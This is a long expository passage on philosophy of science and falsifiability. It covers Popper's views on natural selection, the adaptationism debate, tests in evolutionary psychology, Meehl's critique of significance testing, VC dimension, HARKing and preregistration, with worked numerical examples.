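Popper did not doubt that evolution had happened. Sonleitner (1986), in *What Did Karl Popper Really Say About Evolution?*, points out that Popper's criticism was of natural selection as the mechanism of evolution, and that he thought scientists had tested common ancestry well. The American creationist Duane Gish nevertheless cited him as an authority against evolution itself. Claims about the distant past can have consequences we can check now. For example, if mammals descended from reptiles, there should be fossils that combine features of both.

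In his main argument, Popper supposed that we found life on Mars consisting of exactly three species of bacteria. Darwinists would say that only these three forms were well enough adapted to survive, and they would say the same about one species or none. Popper concluded that the theory does not really predict the variety of life on earth. The philosopher Michael Ruse replied in 1977 that Popper had left out the relevant conditions. If Mars had many separate habitats, and its bacteria varied genetically and had lived there for a very long time, biologists would be worried to find that no new species had formed. Dolbeault (2024), in *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?*, answers that Ruse gave no numbers, so a defender could always say that the habitats were not different enough or the time not long enough.

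This is a fair criticism of Ruse's thought experiment, but biologists can control the conditions in a laboratory. In 1998 Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano grew identical bacteria in flasks of broth. They left some flasks standing, so that conditions differed between the surface, the middle and the bottom, and shook others to keep conditions the same throughout. In the standing flasks, several types evolved within days, including one that forms a mat on the surface. In the shaken flasks, the bacteria stayed much the same.

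Dolbeault also defends Popper's view that natural selection's success with bacteria does not exclude rival explanations. One rival is the idea, associated with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, that organisms change in response to a need and pass the change on. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested a similar idea in 1943, using bacteria and a virus that kills them. If contact with the virus makes a few bacteria resistant, separate cultures should all contain similar numbers of survivors, with a variance roughly equal to the mean. If resistance arises by chance before the virus arrives, a culture in which it arose early will contain many resistant descendants, and most others will contain few or none. In one set of 20 cultures, 11 had no survivors and one had 107. The mean was about 11 and the variance about 700, which showed that the bacteria had not become resistant in response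 to the virus.

Popper retracted his view in a lecture at Cambridge in 1977, saying he had changed his mind about the "testability and logical status" of natural selection. He now thought the theory could be formulated so that it was testable, but that in this form it was not strictly true of everything. According to Dolbeault, the exceptions he had in mind were products of sexual selection, such as the peacock's tail, which helps a male attract mates but not survive. Biologists today count sexual selection as a kind of natural selection, and Popper still thought this broader theory was hard to test. *Popper's Shifting Appraisal of Evolutionary Theory* (2017) likewise argues that he never changed his mind about the substance of his original claim.

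Popper's argument is clearer if we ask which statement he was judging. The claim that natural selection produced every trait of every organism is falsifiable, and it is false. The claim that natural selection has produced some trait somewhere is an existential statement, so no observation could refute it. Biologists mostly claim something in between, that selection produced a particular trait in a particular way. Some of these claims are much easier to test than others.

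### Are the fittest just the survivors?

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", and Darwin added it to later editions of *On the Origin of Species*. Popper thought that biologists can usually tell which organisms are fittest only by seeing which survive, and he called the theory "almost tautological".

Susan Mills and John Beatty gave the standard answer in 1979, and Sober (2006) opens his anthology of the philosophy of evolutionary biology with it. They defined fitness as a propensity, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. An organism's fitness is the number of offspring it can be expected to have in its environment, not the number it actually has. If *p*(*k*) is its chance of having *k* offspring, its fitness is the sum of *k* × *p*(*k*) over every possible *k*. If lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other goes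 on to have children, the twins were still equally fit and differed only in luck.

On this definition, a fitter organism can die while a less fit one survives. Suppose a dark moth has a 0.6 chance of surviving to breed and a pale moth 0.4. In 16 per cent of such pairs, the pale moth will survive and the dark one will die. Among a thousand moths of each colour, however, we should expect about 600 dark survivors and 400 pale ones, and it is very unlikely that more pale moths than dark ones would survive.

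A simple average is not always the right measure of fitness. For example, one type of insect might leave two offspring every year, while another leaves one in bad years and three in good years. Over one bad year and one good year, both average two a year, but the first type ends up with four descendants and the second with three. Philosophers have refined the definition of fitness to deal with such cases, and none of the refinements makes it circular.

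The claim that types with higher expected success will tend to increase is still close to a truth of probability. The scientific claims are about which traits raise expected success, where and why. In the peppered moth, for example, the dark form became common in industrial England and later declined. Biologists attributed both changes to birds, which would find pale moths more easily on sooty trees and dark ones on clean trees. Critics doubted that birds ate enough moths to cause these changes. To test this, the geneticist Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths near Cambridge over six years and recorded which ones birds took. Dark moths were about 10 per cent less likely than pale ones to survive each day, a difference large enough to account for the recent decline of the dark form. If birds had taken both forms equally, that would have been strong evidence against the explanation, even though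 the dark moths would still have been declining.

### What Darwin said would refute him

Darwin named several observations that would defeat his theory. He wrote in 1859 that it would "absolutely break down" if anyone could show that a complex organ could not have formed through many small, successive changes. A part of one species that existed only for the good of another would "annihilate" it. The theory would also fail if many structures had been created just to look beautiful to people.

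The condition about complex organs is weaker than it sounds. A critic would have to prove that no series of small steps could have produced the organ, and Darwin advised extreme caution in concluding this, because the organ may once have had a different use. He thought that lungs came from an organ that had first kept fish afloat, though biologists now think that organ came from lungs. The condition about other species is more useful, because biologists know what they would have to look for. Some naturalists believed that the rattlesnake has a rattle to warn its prey. Darwin replied that he would almost as soon believe that a cat curls the end of its tail before springing in order to warn the mouse. A structure that put its owner at a disadvantage and benefited only another species would be a real difficulty for his theory.

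Darwin also saw how easily people can invent a use for a trait. If green woodpeckers were the only kind, he wrote, he would have thought their colour a beautiful adaptation for hiding in trees. But there are many black and pied woodpeckers, which live in trees too. Other naturalists had said that young mammals have gaps between their skull bones to make birth easier. Darwin pointed out that young birds and reptiles have these gaps too, though they only have to get out of an egg. The gaps may be essential for birth in mammals, but they probably did not evolve for it.

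### The spandrels of San Marco

In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, two biologists at Harvard, accused their colleagues of forgetting this lesson. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* begins with St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where the main dome rests on four round arches that leave a tapering triangular space at each corner. These spaces, which Gould and Lewontin called spandrels, are a by-product of putting a dome on round arches. Artists filled each one with a mosaic that fits so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the space for it.

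The philosopher Daniel Dennett later objected that builders could have filled the corners in other ways, so even the spandrels were partly a matter of design. His objection weakens the example slightly, but not the argument that a trait's present usefulness does not show why it exists. Gould and Lewontin compared their opponents to Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who thinks we have noses so that we can wear spectacles. Gould, who later said he had written virtually all of the paper, explained that he was attacking the belief that selection is responsible for everything in the form of organisms, not natural selection itself.

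In "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm" (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized adaptationism, the practice of explaining traits mainly as products of selection for some function. They said that adaptationists divide an organism into separate traits and propose a use for each. If one proposal fails, they try another, and if they run out, they assume that a good one has yet to be found. Critics call these proposals "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales for children. In one of the tales, the elephant has a long trunk because a crocodile pulled its nose.

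One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was a study of mountain bluebirds by the psychologist David Barash. While the resident male was away, Barash put a stuffed male near the nest, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The returning male was most aggressive, towards both the dummy and his mate, the first time. Barash explained that a male gains by driving off rivals while his mate can still conceive another male's young. Gould and Lewontin thought the bird might have learned that the dummy was harmless. Barash could have checked this by showing the dummy to some pairs for the first time after the eggs were laid.

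Other researchers repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, and the males never attacked their mates. The researchers kept the theory and suggested that spare females might be scarcer in this species, so that a male who drove his mate away would struggle to replace her. Gould and Lewontin presented this as a typical rescue of a theory. The suggestion was convenient, but it could be tested by counting unmated females in both species. The researchers would have been at fault only if they had treated it as established without testing it.

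Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to consider several alternatives to adaptation:

- **Genetic drift**, which is change by chance. In a population of *N* animals, each with two copies of a gene, a new mutation that makes no difference to survival has a 1 in 2*N* chance of eventually replacing all the other versions. Chance can also eliminate useful mutations. One that raises an animal's expected number of offspring by 1 per cent has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through a large population.
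- **By-products.** Blood is red because haemoglobin is red, and selection favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen.
- **Developmental constraint.** The way an embryo grows limits what selection can change. Mammal embryos still form gill arches like those of their fish ancestors, because later stages of development depend on them.

### Can biologists test adaptationism?

Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, agreed that the literature contained absurd adaptive explanations, though he thought the worst were several generations old. But he saw nothing wrong with trying another hypothesis when one fails, since scientists in every field do it. Researchers studying how birds find their way home investigated the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell one after another. He also thought that asking what an organ is for leads to discoveries. Asking why veins have valves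 helped William Harvey discover the circulation of the blood.

Mayr's reply is convincing as long as a failed hypothesis counts as a failure. He weakened it by adding that biologists should attribute a trait to chance only after every attempt to explain it by selection has failed. Biologists following this rule would never have to stop, because they can always consider another possible use for the trait. Lakatos similarly did not say when scientists should abandon a research programme. Mayr defended the rule by saying that nobody can prove that a change happened by chance.

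Biologists can work out what chance alone should produce and compare it with what they find. Some changes in a gene alter the protein it codes for, while silent changes do not. If both kinds spread only by chance, a process called drift, protein-altering changes should make up about the same proportion of the differences between species as of the differences within them. In 1991 John McDonald and Martin Kreitman compared one gene in three species of fruit fly. Between the species they found 7 protein-altering changes and 17 silent ones, or 29 per cent protein-altering. Within the species they found 2 protein-altering changes and 42 silent ones, or about 5 per cent. They concluded that selection had probably spread some of the protein-altering changes. If the percentages had been similar, they would have had no evidence of this.

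Comparing species is another way to test an adaptive explanation. Mayr gave the example of the bristles and spines on fleas. Robert Traub had found that unrelated fleas living on the same kind of mammal often have similar bristles, which suit the stiffness and length of its hair. The match is so close that Traub could look at an unfamiliar flea and describe some features of its host. If a comparison fails, Mayr wrote, either selection did not produce the trait or there is more than one way to adapt to the same conditions. The second possibility lets a biologist keep the adaptive explanation after a failed comparison, so a biologist who suggests it should have to say what the other way is.

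The English biologist John Maynard Smith defended the use of optimality models, which calculate the best possible value of a trait and compare it with the real one. He argued in 1978 that biologists who use these models assume that nature optimises and test everything else in the model, such as what the animal can do and what it gains by doing it. This accurately describes how biologists work, but it places optimality in what Lakatos called the hard core, so a failed prediction never counts against adaptationism itself.

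Orzack and Sober, in *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism* (1994), wanted to test that core as well. They distinguished three claims: that selection acts on most traits, that it is an important cause of them, and that it is the only cause a biologist needs to consider. Sickle-cell disease shows the difference between the last two. In places with malaria, people do best with one copy of the sickle-cell gene and one normal copy. Selection has kept the gene common there, so selection is clearly important. But on average only half the children of two such parents inherit the same combination, so the whole population can never have it.

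Orzack and Sober proposed testing the claim that selection is enough to explain a trait by building a "censored" model, which includes selection and leaves out everything else, and checking whether its predictions agree with measurements. Sober (1996), in *Evolution and Optimality*, compares this with dropping objects. A calculation that ignores air resistance works for a bowling ball but not for a feather, and adaptationists think most traits are like bowling balls. If biologists ran this test on many traits, they could count how often the censored model was good enough.

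The proposal remains disputed. In *Testing Adaptationism*, Brandon and Rausher (2017) consider both the hypothesis and the method seriously flawed. The philosopher Zhang argued in 2022 that adaptationism as a whole is virtually impossible to test without making arbitrary choices, since the result would depend on finding a representative sample of traits. Such a sample is hard to define because a biologist can count a beak as one trait or its length, depth and curve as three.

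Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, thinks that people have mixed up three views: that selection is the most powerful cause of evolution, that the appearance of design is the most important thing for biologists to explain, and, more modestly, that looking for adaptations is a good way to do research. Evidence about how common adaptations are bears directly only on the first. Queller (1995) judged that Mayr, Maynard Smith and others had effectively answered Gould and Lewontin, whose paper he called a polemic and a rhetorical masterpiece. Mayr and the others did answer the suggestion that adaptationism is worthless, but they did not show that biologists routinely consider the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the benefits of the clearer standards that came out of the debate as "not yet fully realized". Successful tests are easier to find for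 individual adaptive hypotheses.

### Flies, wasps and great tits

Male dung flies wait around fresh cow dung for females to arrive. If a female has already mated, the new male's sperm displaces most of the earlier male's, and the longer he mates the more of her eggs he fertilises. But each extra minute adds less than the one before, and he could spend the time looking for another female. Geoff Parker, an English biologist, calculated how long a male should continue. If *g*(*t*) is the share of eggs he fertilises by mating for *t* minutes, and he needs about 156 minutes to find a female and to guard her afterwards, he should choose the *t* that maximises:

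*g*(*t*) / (156 + *t*)

Parker predicted 41 minutes. The average was 36.

A prediction that is 5 minutes out is too inaccurate to show that selection is all we need to consider, but it is impressive compared with a vague statement that males should mate for a sensible length of time. Parker could easily have produced a perfect match by supposing that mating has some small extra disadvantage, such as a risk from predators, and choosing its size to give 36 minutes. But he had less freedom than this suggests, because he had measured the quantities in his formula separately. To find *g*(*t*), he interrupted matings at different times and used males sterilised by radiation, so that whether an egg hatched showed which male had fertilised it. He and his colleagues later improved the model by including the males' size. Large males stop sooner, as expected from their faster sperm transfer.

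Fig wasps provide a test of how many sons a mother should have. One or more females crawl into a fig, lay their eggs and die there. Their offspring mate inside the fig, and only the daughters leave. If a fig has one mother, her sons compete only with each other, and she needs just enough of them to fertilise her daughters. If it has several mothers, a son can also mate with other females' daughters, so sons become more valuable. William Hamilton worked out the consequences in 1967. Suppose *n* mothers lay equal numbers of eggs, the others make a fraction *r* of theirs male, and one mother makes a fraction *x* male. Her success is proportional to:

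(1 − *x*) + *x* × [(1 − *x*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *r*)] / [*x* + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The first term counts her daughters. The second counts the females her sons fertilise, on the assumption that all the males in the fig have an equal chance. No mother can do better by changing her own fraction when everyone uses *r* = (*n* − 1) / 2*n*. Male wasps develop from unfertilised eggs and wasps in figs often mate with relatives, which changes the best fraction to (*n* − 1)(2*n* − 1) / *n*(4*n* − 1). The two formulas give:

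| Mothers in the fig | Sons, simple model | Sons, allowing for wasp genetics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | as few as possible | as few as possible |
| 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 3 | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 40% | 38% |
| very many | 50% | 50% |

Lone fig wasp mothers do have very few sons, often around one in ten offspring, and the proportion rises as more females share a fig. The biologist Edward Allen Herre also found in 1985 that, as the theory predicts, species with more inbreeding had fewer sons when the number of mothers was the same. But Herre, Machado and West concluded in a chapter of *Adaptationism and Optimality* that the model is right about the general patterns in fig wasps and seldom about the exact figures, and that biologists must test its assumptions separately before drawing conclusions.

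A defender of the theory could explain any mismatch between predicted and observed sex ratios by supposing that more or fewer females had laid eggs than the researcher thought. This is difficult with fig wasps because the dead mothers stay in the fig, where researchers can count them. A defender could also say that wasps cannot count. This need not be an excuse, because researchers can then ask what the wasps do instead. In one species, mothers lay mostly sons first and daughters later. A female who shares a fig has room for fewer eggs, so a larger proportion of them are sons even if she takes no notice of the other females. This habit produces roughly the predicted sex ratio and explains why the match is not exact.

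In the 1940s, the English ornithologist David Lack proposed that birds lay the number of eggs that gives them the most surviving young. This prediction failed for great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford. Between 1960 and 1982 they laid an average of about 8.5 eggs per nest, but the nests with 12 eggs produced the most survivors.

Several repairs were possible, with different consequences. Mark Boyce and Christopher Perrins pointed out in 1987 that large clutches did especially badly in bad years, and a type that does badly in some years can lose out in the long run even if its average number of surviving young is high. Another suggestion was that each pair lays as many eggs as it can cope with, and that only the best parents in the best territories can manage 12. Researchers can test this by moving chicks between nests, although it looks like a just-so story in which whatever number a bird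 lays is the right number for that bird. Giving the average bird extra chicks should increase the number that survive if it lays too few eggs, but should gain it little or nothing if it already lays the right number. In 1988 Richard Pettifor, Perrins and Robin McCleery reported that parents generally did best when they raised about the number they had laid.

### Stories about the human mind

Evolutionary psychologists explain human thoughts and feelings as adaptations, usually to the lives of our hunter-gatherer ancestors. These explanations are hard to test because people live too long for breeding experiments, our closest extinct relatives left no record of their feelings, and nobody knows exactly how our ancestors lived. That makes it easy to invent a past in which almost any habit would have been useful.

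The psychologists Timothy Ketelaar and Bruce Ellis argued in 2000 that evolutionary psychology is a progressive research programme in Lakatos's sense. Its core is the general theory of evolution by natural selection. More specific theories surround this core, and each leads to hypotheses about behaviour, so the failure of one hypothesis need not count against the core. One of these theories is Robert Trivers's idea that the sex that invests more in its young will be choosier about mates. It implies that females should compete for males where males do most of the caring. Biologists have found this in jacanas, wading birds whose males look after the eggs, and in several species of pipefish.

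Ketelaar and Ellis were right that one false hypothesis does not refute a whole field. But the success of Trivers's theory with jacanas gives little support to a particular claim about why people feel jealous or prefer one face to another, so each claim about human beings needs its own evidence.

In *Adapting Minds* (2005), the philosopher David Buller accepted that the human mind evolved but attacked some of the best-known claims of evolutionary psychology. One came from Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, who had found that step-parents abuse children far more often than genetic parents do, and argued that selection shaped parents to love their own children more. Buller suggested that officials may be quicker to record an injury as abuse if there is a step-parent in the home. If this were the whole explanation, the difference should be much smaller for killings, which are harder to mistake for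 accidents, but Daly and Wilson found that it was larger. In Canada, stepfathers beat small children to death at more than a hundred times the rate of genetic fathers, although very few stepfathers ever do so. This answers Buller's objection but does not prove the evolutionary explanation, because men who become stepfathers may differ from other men in ways that have nothing to do with being unrelated to the child.

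The philosopher Subrena Smith raised a more general difficulty, which she called the matching problem, in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2020). To show that a present-day mental mechanism is an adaptation to ancestral life, psychologists must show that our ancestors had the same kind of mechanism, that it did the same job, and that we inherited ours from them because theirs did that job. Smith thought they have no way to do this and concluded that evolutionary psychology, as its supporters understand it, is impossible.

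Smith's conclusion is too strong if biologists can infer the history of other traits by comparing living species, as Traub did with fleas. Comparison can help with human traits that also occur in other primates, such as fear of snakes, but it helps much less with traits that only people have. Smith also raises a problem that defences based on falsifiability tend to miss. If a psychologist uses an evolutionary story to predict how people behave today and the prediction comes true, that supports the claim about present behaviour. But it adds little support for the story about the past if someone who knew nothing about evolution would have made the same prediction.

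Psychologists have sometimes given up a hypothesis after testing it. In the late 1990s several researchers proposed that women's taste in men changes during the menstrual cycle. They reasoned that masculine men might carry better genes but make less devoted partners, so women should find them more attractive on the few days each month when they can conceive. Small studies supported the idea, beginning with a 1999 experiment in which women preferred slightly more masculine faces on fertile days. But researchers defined the fertile days in different ways and measured masculinity in faces, bodies, voices and smells. With so many combinations to choose from, they could easily find one that supported the hypothesis. In 2014 two teams reviewed the studies and reached opposite conclusions.

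In 2018 Benedict Jones and colleagues reported a much larger study. They tested 584 women repeatedly and measured the hormones in their saliva, so they did not have to guess when the women were fertile. The women's preferences for masculine faces did not change with their hormone levels. Jones and one of his colleagues, Lisa DeBruine, had earlier published evidence for the hypothesis. Also in 2018, Julia Jünger and colleagues, who had registered their predictions in advance, showed pictures of men's bodies to 157 women. The women found men's bodies more attractive on fertile days, whether or not the bodies were masculine. A simpler hypothesis, that women's interest in men rises on fertile days, has therefore largely replaced the original one.

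Some supporters tried to save the original hypothesis. Steven Gangestad and colleagues reanalysed Jünger's data in 2019 with a different choice of measures and found some signs of the predicted change. Jünger's colleagues responded by running the analysis with every combination of reasonable choices, and few of the combinations supported the hypothesis.

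## How can a theory be built so that it could turn out wrong?

A psychologist can register a prediction in advance and test it on thousands of people, yet still run very little risk of being wrong. Many predictions in psychology state only that one group will score higher than another. The American psychologist Paul Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, showed that a theory gains little support when a prediction like this comes true.

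### Meehl's paradox

Meehl noticed that better measurement makes a theory's tests harder to pass in physics but usually makes them easier to pass in psychology.

Psychologists often test a prediction by trying to reject the "null hypothesis" that two groups do not differ. They calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they found. If it would do so less than 5 per cent of the time, they call the difference statistically significant and count it in favour of the theory that predicted it.

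Meehl objected that the null hypothesis is almost always false, because people who differ in one way nearly always differ slightly in others. He and his colleague David Lykken analysed data on more than 55,000 high school seniors in Minnesota, covering 45 variables such as birth order, religion, dancing and interest in woodworking. They found a statistically significant relationship between 91 per cent of the possible pairs of variables.

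If there is always some difference, a prediction about its direction has an even chance of being right. Meehl imagined drawing a theory at random from one urn and an experiment at random from another, then predicting that the experimental group will score higher. The prediction is right half the time, even though the theory has nothing to do with the experiment. Meehl compared this to forecasting rain for 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

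In a small study, psychologists will often miss the difference, so even a lucky guess usually fails the test. Suppose the true difference is a tenth of a standard deviation, or 1.5 points on an IQ test, and a worthless theory is equally likely to predict either direction. The chances of a significant result in the predicted direction are then:

| People in each group | Theory that has the direction right | Worthless theory |
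|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13% | 7% |
| 500 | 47% | 24% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

The evidence from a success stays weak however large the study is. In every row of the table, a theory that has the direction right is about twice as likely to succeed as a worthless one, so a success can at most double the odds in its favour. Meehl concluded that a success becomes weaker evidence as experiments improve, because a worthless theory succeeds more often, but a theory that has the direction right also succeeds more often. A failure becomes much stronger evidence as studies get larger, since in the largest study a theory that has the direction right almost never fails.

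Physicists usually predict a number. Suppose a quantity could be anywhere from 0 to 100 and a theory puts it at 50. If physicists can measure it to within 10, a worthless theory has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing with the result. If they can measure it to within 1, the chance is only 2 per cent. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds in the theory's favour by about 5 with the first measurement and about 50 with the second.

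Meehl doubted that psychologists were ready to predict exact numbers. In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman agrees with Meehl's criticism but does not think psychologists should imitate physics, because too many things go on in a person's head. He recommends that they build the best model available, knowing it is imperfect, and collect data until they can build a better one.

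A theory can run a substantial risk of being wrong without predicting an exact number. Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, answered Meehl with a "good-enough principle", under which researchers decide beforehand how close a result must be to the prediction. Setting a minimum size for an effect also makes a prediction riskier. Suppose the true differences in some field follow a bell curve centred on zero, with about two thirds of them smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. A prediction that a difference will be positive is right by luck half the time, but a prediction that it will be at least 0.3 standard deviations is right by luck only 7 per cent of the time.

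Meehl also complained that psychologists admired ingenious experiments too much. For example, a researcher might invent a subtle way to make people anxious. If her prediction fails, she can plausibly say that they were not anxious. She then tests that explanation with another experiment, which relies on new doubtful assumptions. Meehl thought someone could build a career this way without refuting or supporting any part of a theory. One precaution is to check that the method makes people anxious before using it to test anything else.

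### What a good fit leaves out

Some psychologists state their theories as equations with free parameters. Roberts and Pashler argued in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000) that a close fit to the data is not enough to support such a theory. Readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether any of them were likely to occur.

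Suppose a theory of memory fits the finding that students forget half of a list of words within a day. If a psychologist could have adjusted the theory to fit any amount of forgetting, the fit is no evidence for it. If the theory allows only 45 to 55 per cent of the words to be forgotten, but the measurement is uncertain by 30 percentage points, the data cannot show whether the theory is right. And if the theory predicts only that students forget more in a week than in an hour, precise data will support it, but only with a result that everyone already expected.

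Roberts and Pashler knew of no theory that had been supported mainly by good fits to data and had then led to demonstrable progress. Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe offered six counterexamples, including Kepler's work. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler said that Kepler's work showed good practice, because it was clear which observations would have contradicted it. They were right about Kepler, but this response makes their historical claim hard to refute, since most theories that last will have ruled something out.

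*Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* (Vanpaemel, 2020) describes a way to calculate whether a test is strong. Before the experiment, researchers write down how probable each result is according to the theory and how plausible it is regardless of the theory. The test is strong if only a small part of the plausible range is probable under the theory.

### How flexible is a theory?

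Popper's dimension measures a theory's flexibility roughly, by counting its free parameters. The Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed another measure of flexibility for rules that sort things into two classes. *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) compares their measure with Popper's.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that, however they are then labelled, some rule in the set sorts them correctly.

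Suppose a researcher plots people's heights and weights on a graph and claims that a straight line can separate the men from the women. Three people whose points form a triangle can never refute her claim. If they are all the same sex, she draws the line to one side of them. If one differs from the other two, she draws the line between that person's point and the other two.

Wherever four people's points fall on a graph, they can be labelled as men and women in some way that no straight line can separate. If one point is inside the triangle formed by the others, or on its edge, no line can separate a man at that point from women at the other three. If the points are the corners of a four-sided figure, no line can separate two men at opposite corners from two women at the other corners. The VC dimension of straight lines on a graph is therefore three.

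The VC dimension helps to show how far to trust a rule that has worked so far. If *h* is the VC dimension and *n* is the number of people in the sample, then with a probability of at least 95 per cent:

error rate on new people ≤ error rate in the sample + √{[*h*(ln(2*n*/*h*) + 1) + 4.4] / *n*}

This assumes that the sample and the new people are random draws from the same population. For a straight line and a sample of 1,000, the added term is about 0.16. A line that puts 5 per cent of the sample on the wrong side should therefore misclassify no more than about 21 per cent of new people. With a sample of 10,000, the limit is about 11 per cent. This guarantee does not hold if the VC dimension is infinite.

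A rule can have an infinite VC dimension with only one free parameter. Suppose the rule is to label a number *x* as plus if sin(*bx*) is positive and minus if it is negative, and the researcher may choose *b*. She can then give the numbers 0.1 and 0.01 any labels she likes:

| Value of *b* | Label of 0.1 | Label of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| π | plus | plus |
| 11π | minus | plus |
| 101π | plus | minus |
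| 111π | minus | minus |

The same method works if she adds 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, so she can fit any number of points. But it does not work for every set of points. For example, no value of *b* gives the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels plus, plus, minus, plus.

Popper's dimension is one less than the smallest number of observations that could contradict a theory. Three people can contradict the claim about straight lines if their points are in a row and the middle person is of the opposite sex to the other two. Popper's dimension is therefore two, while the VC dimension is three. Corfield and colleagues suggest that Popper may have made a mistake or had a different purpose. Vapnik wanted to know how well a rule will work on data that arrive by chance, whereas Popper's scientist looks for observations that could contradict the theory. Having found a woman and a larger man, the scientist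 would look for a still larger woman in line with them.

The two numbers disagree because they have different purposes. Popper described sine curves as simple, but the sine rule can fit any labels with only one free parameter. It is therefore still a counterexample to his suggestion that the number of free parameters shows how testable a theory is.

Economists have tried a more direct method for theories that predict quantities. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) fit a theory to randomly generated data sets and divide its error on each one by the error of a simple baseline prediction. The average of these ratios is the theory's "restrictiveness", which is 0 if the theory fits every data set perfectly and 1 if it never does better than the baseline.

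They applied this to prospect theory, which describes how people choose between gambles and allows for their giving too much weight to small probabilities. The data recorded the guaranteed sum that people considered equal in value to each of 50 gambles. A version of the theory with three free parameters predicted these sums almost as well as possible. But even with only three parameters, it also fitted random data quite well, so its success with real people was less impressive than it looked. A version with two parameters did nearly as well on the real data and was much more restrictive.

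Economists also have views about which parameter values are plausible, as Einsiedler (2026) points out in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*. Einsiedler took these values from earlier research instead of fitting them to the new data. With these values, prospect theory kept 66 per cent of its predictive success, and expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, kept 85 per cent. A third theory, disappointment aversion, kept only 3 per cent, so nearly all its success had come from fitting. The equations alone ruled out few outcomes, but the values from earlier research ruled out most of the rest. Researchers can therefore make a flexible theory much riskier by fixing its parameters before they collect new data.

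### Explanations made after the results

In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term "HARKing", short for "hypothesising after the results are known". He used it to criticise researchers who find a pattern in their data, think of a hypothesis to explain it, and write as if they had predicted it.

If a drug has no effect and a researcher tests it on 20 unrelated measures, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 per cent. If she names one measure beforehand, the chance is 5 per cent. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a severe test, in Mayo's sense, as one that would very probably have revealed a flaw if there was one. Searching through 20 measures for a success is therefore not a severe test.

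By this standard, whether the evidence was known before the theory matters only because it affects how easily a false claim could have passed the test. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit could therefore support general relativity even though astronomers already knew about it.

Chen (2025), in *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, argues that it can be better to theorise after seeing the results. Suppose there are 100 investment strategies whose true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each is measured with random error that has the same standard deviation. If a researcher cannot tell the strategies apart in advance and chooses one before seeing the data, its true quality will be 0 on average. If she instead chooses the one that measures best, its measured quality will be about 3.5 on average and its true quality about 1.8. She will overstate how good the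 strategy is, but on average it will still be much better than one chosen in advance.

Making people predict first has the different advantage of exposing bad theories. Chen compares the two effects in a model where good theories rule out many poor ideas in advance and bad theories rule out none. If good theories rule out the worst 98 per cent of ideas, theorising after seeing the data lowers the quality of published ideas by 30 per cent. If they rule out only the worst 75 per cent, the two policies do equally well, and if they rule out fewer, it is better to look at the data first. Chen thinks economists now have so much data, and theories of such similar quality, that they should usually theorise afterwards and should not follow plans they registered in advance.

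This advice makes sense for choosing an idea to investigate, but the inflated figure of 3.5 shows why the same data cannot also test the idea. Chen accepts that the argument fails if nobody tests theories on later data. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2025) gives some reason to worry about this. It studied replications that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020 as comments on earlier papers. Economists barely cited the comments and went on citing the original papers as before, even when a comment had found serious problems.

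Chen reads this as evidence that economists may have made their theories immune to refutation. The study supports a narrower conclusion, because it measured how economists responded to criticism of particular papers, not whether their theories were falsifiable. But Chen's policy relies on later tests to correct mistakes, so it will work badly if economists ignore those tests.

### What registration can and cannot do

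Preregistration means recording a prediction and an analysis plan before collecting the data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues thought it plausible that registered reports lower the rate by reducing selective publication and false positive results. Researchers may also choose this format for hypotheses they doubt, which would account for some of the difference.

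The 96 per cent figure is suspicious even without the comparison. If every hypothesis had been true, each study would still have needed about a 96 per cent chance of detecting the effect to produce it. *The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) estimates that the typical chance in psychology before recent reforms was about 35 per cent.

Pollanen also shows why larger samples would not be enough. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses and 100 are true. With enormous samples, they will detect all 100 real effects. But at the usual 5 per cent threshold, they will also get significant results for about 45 of the 900 false hypotheses, so only 69 per cent of their positive findings will be correct. If they also require a significant result from a second, independent study, only about 2 false hypotheses will pass both tests.

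Pollanen assumes that one hypothesis in ten is true. The calculation also treats most effects as completely absent, whereas Meehl thought almost none are. Whichever view is right, a large sample alone cannot give a theory strong support.

Preregistration stops a researcher from choosing among 20 measures after seeing the results, but it does not make a vague prediction risky.

### The theory crisis

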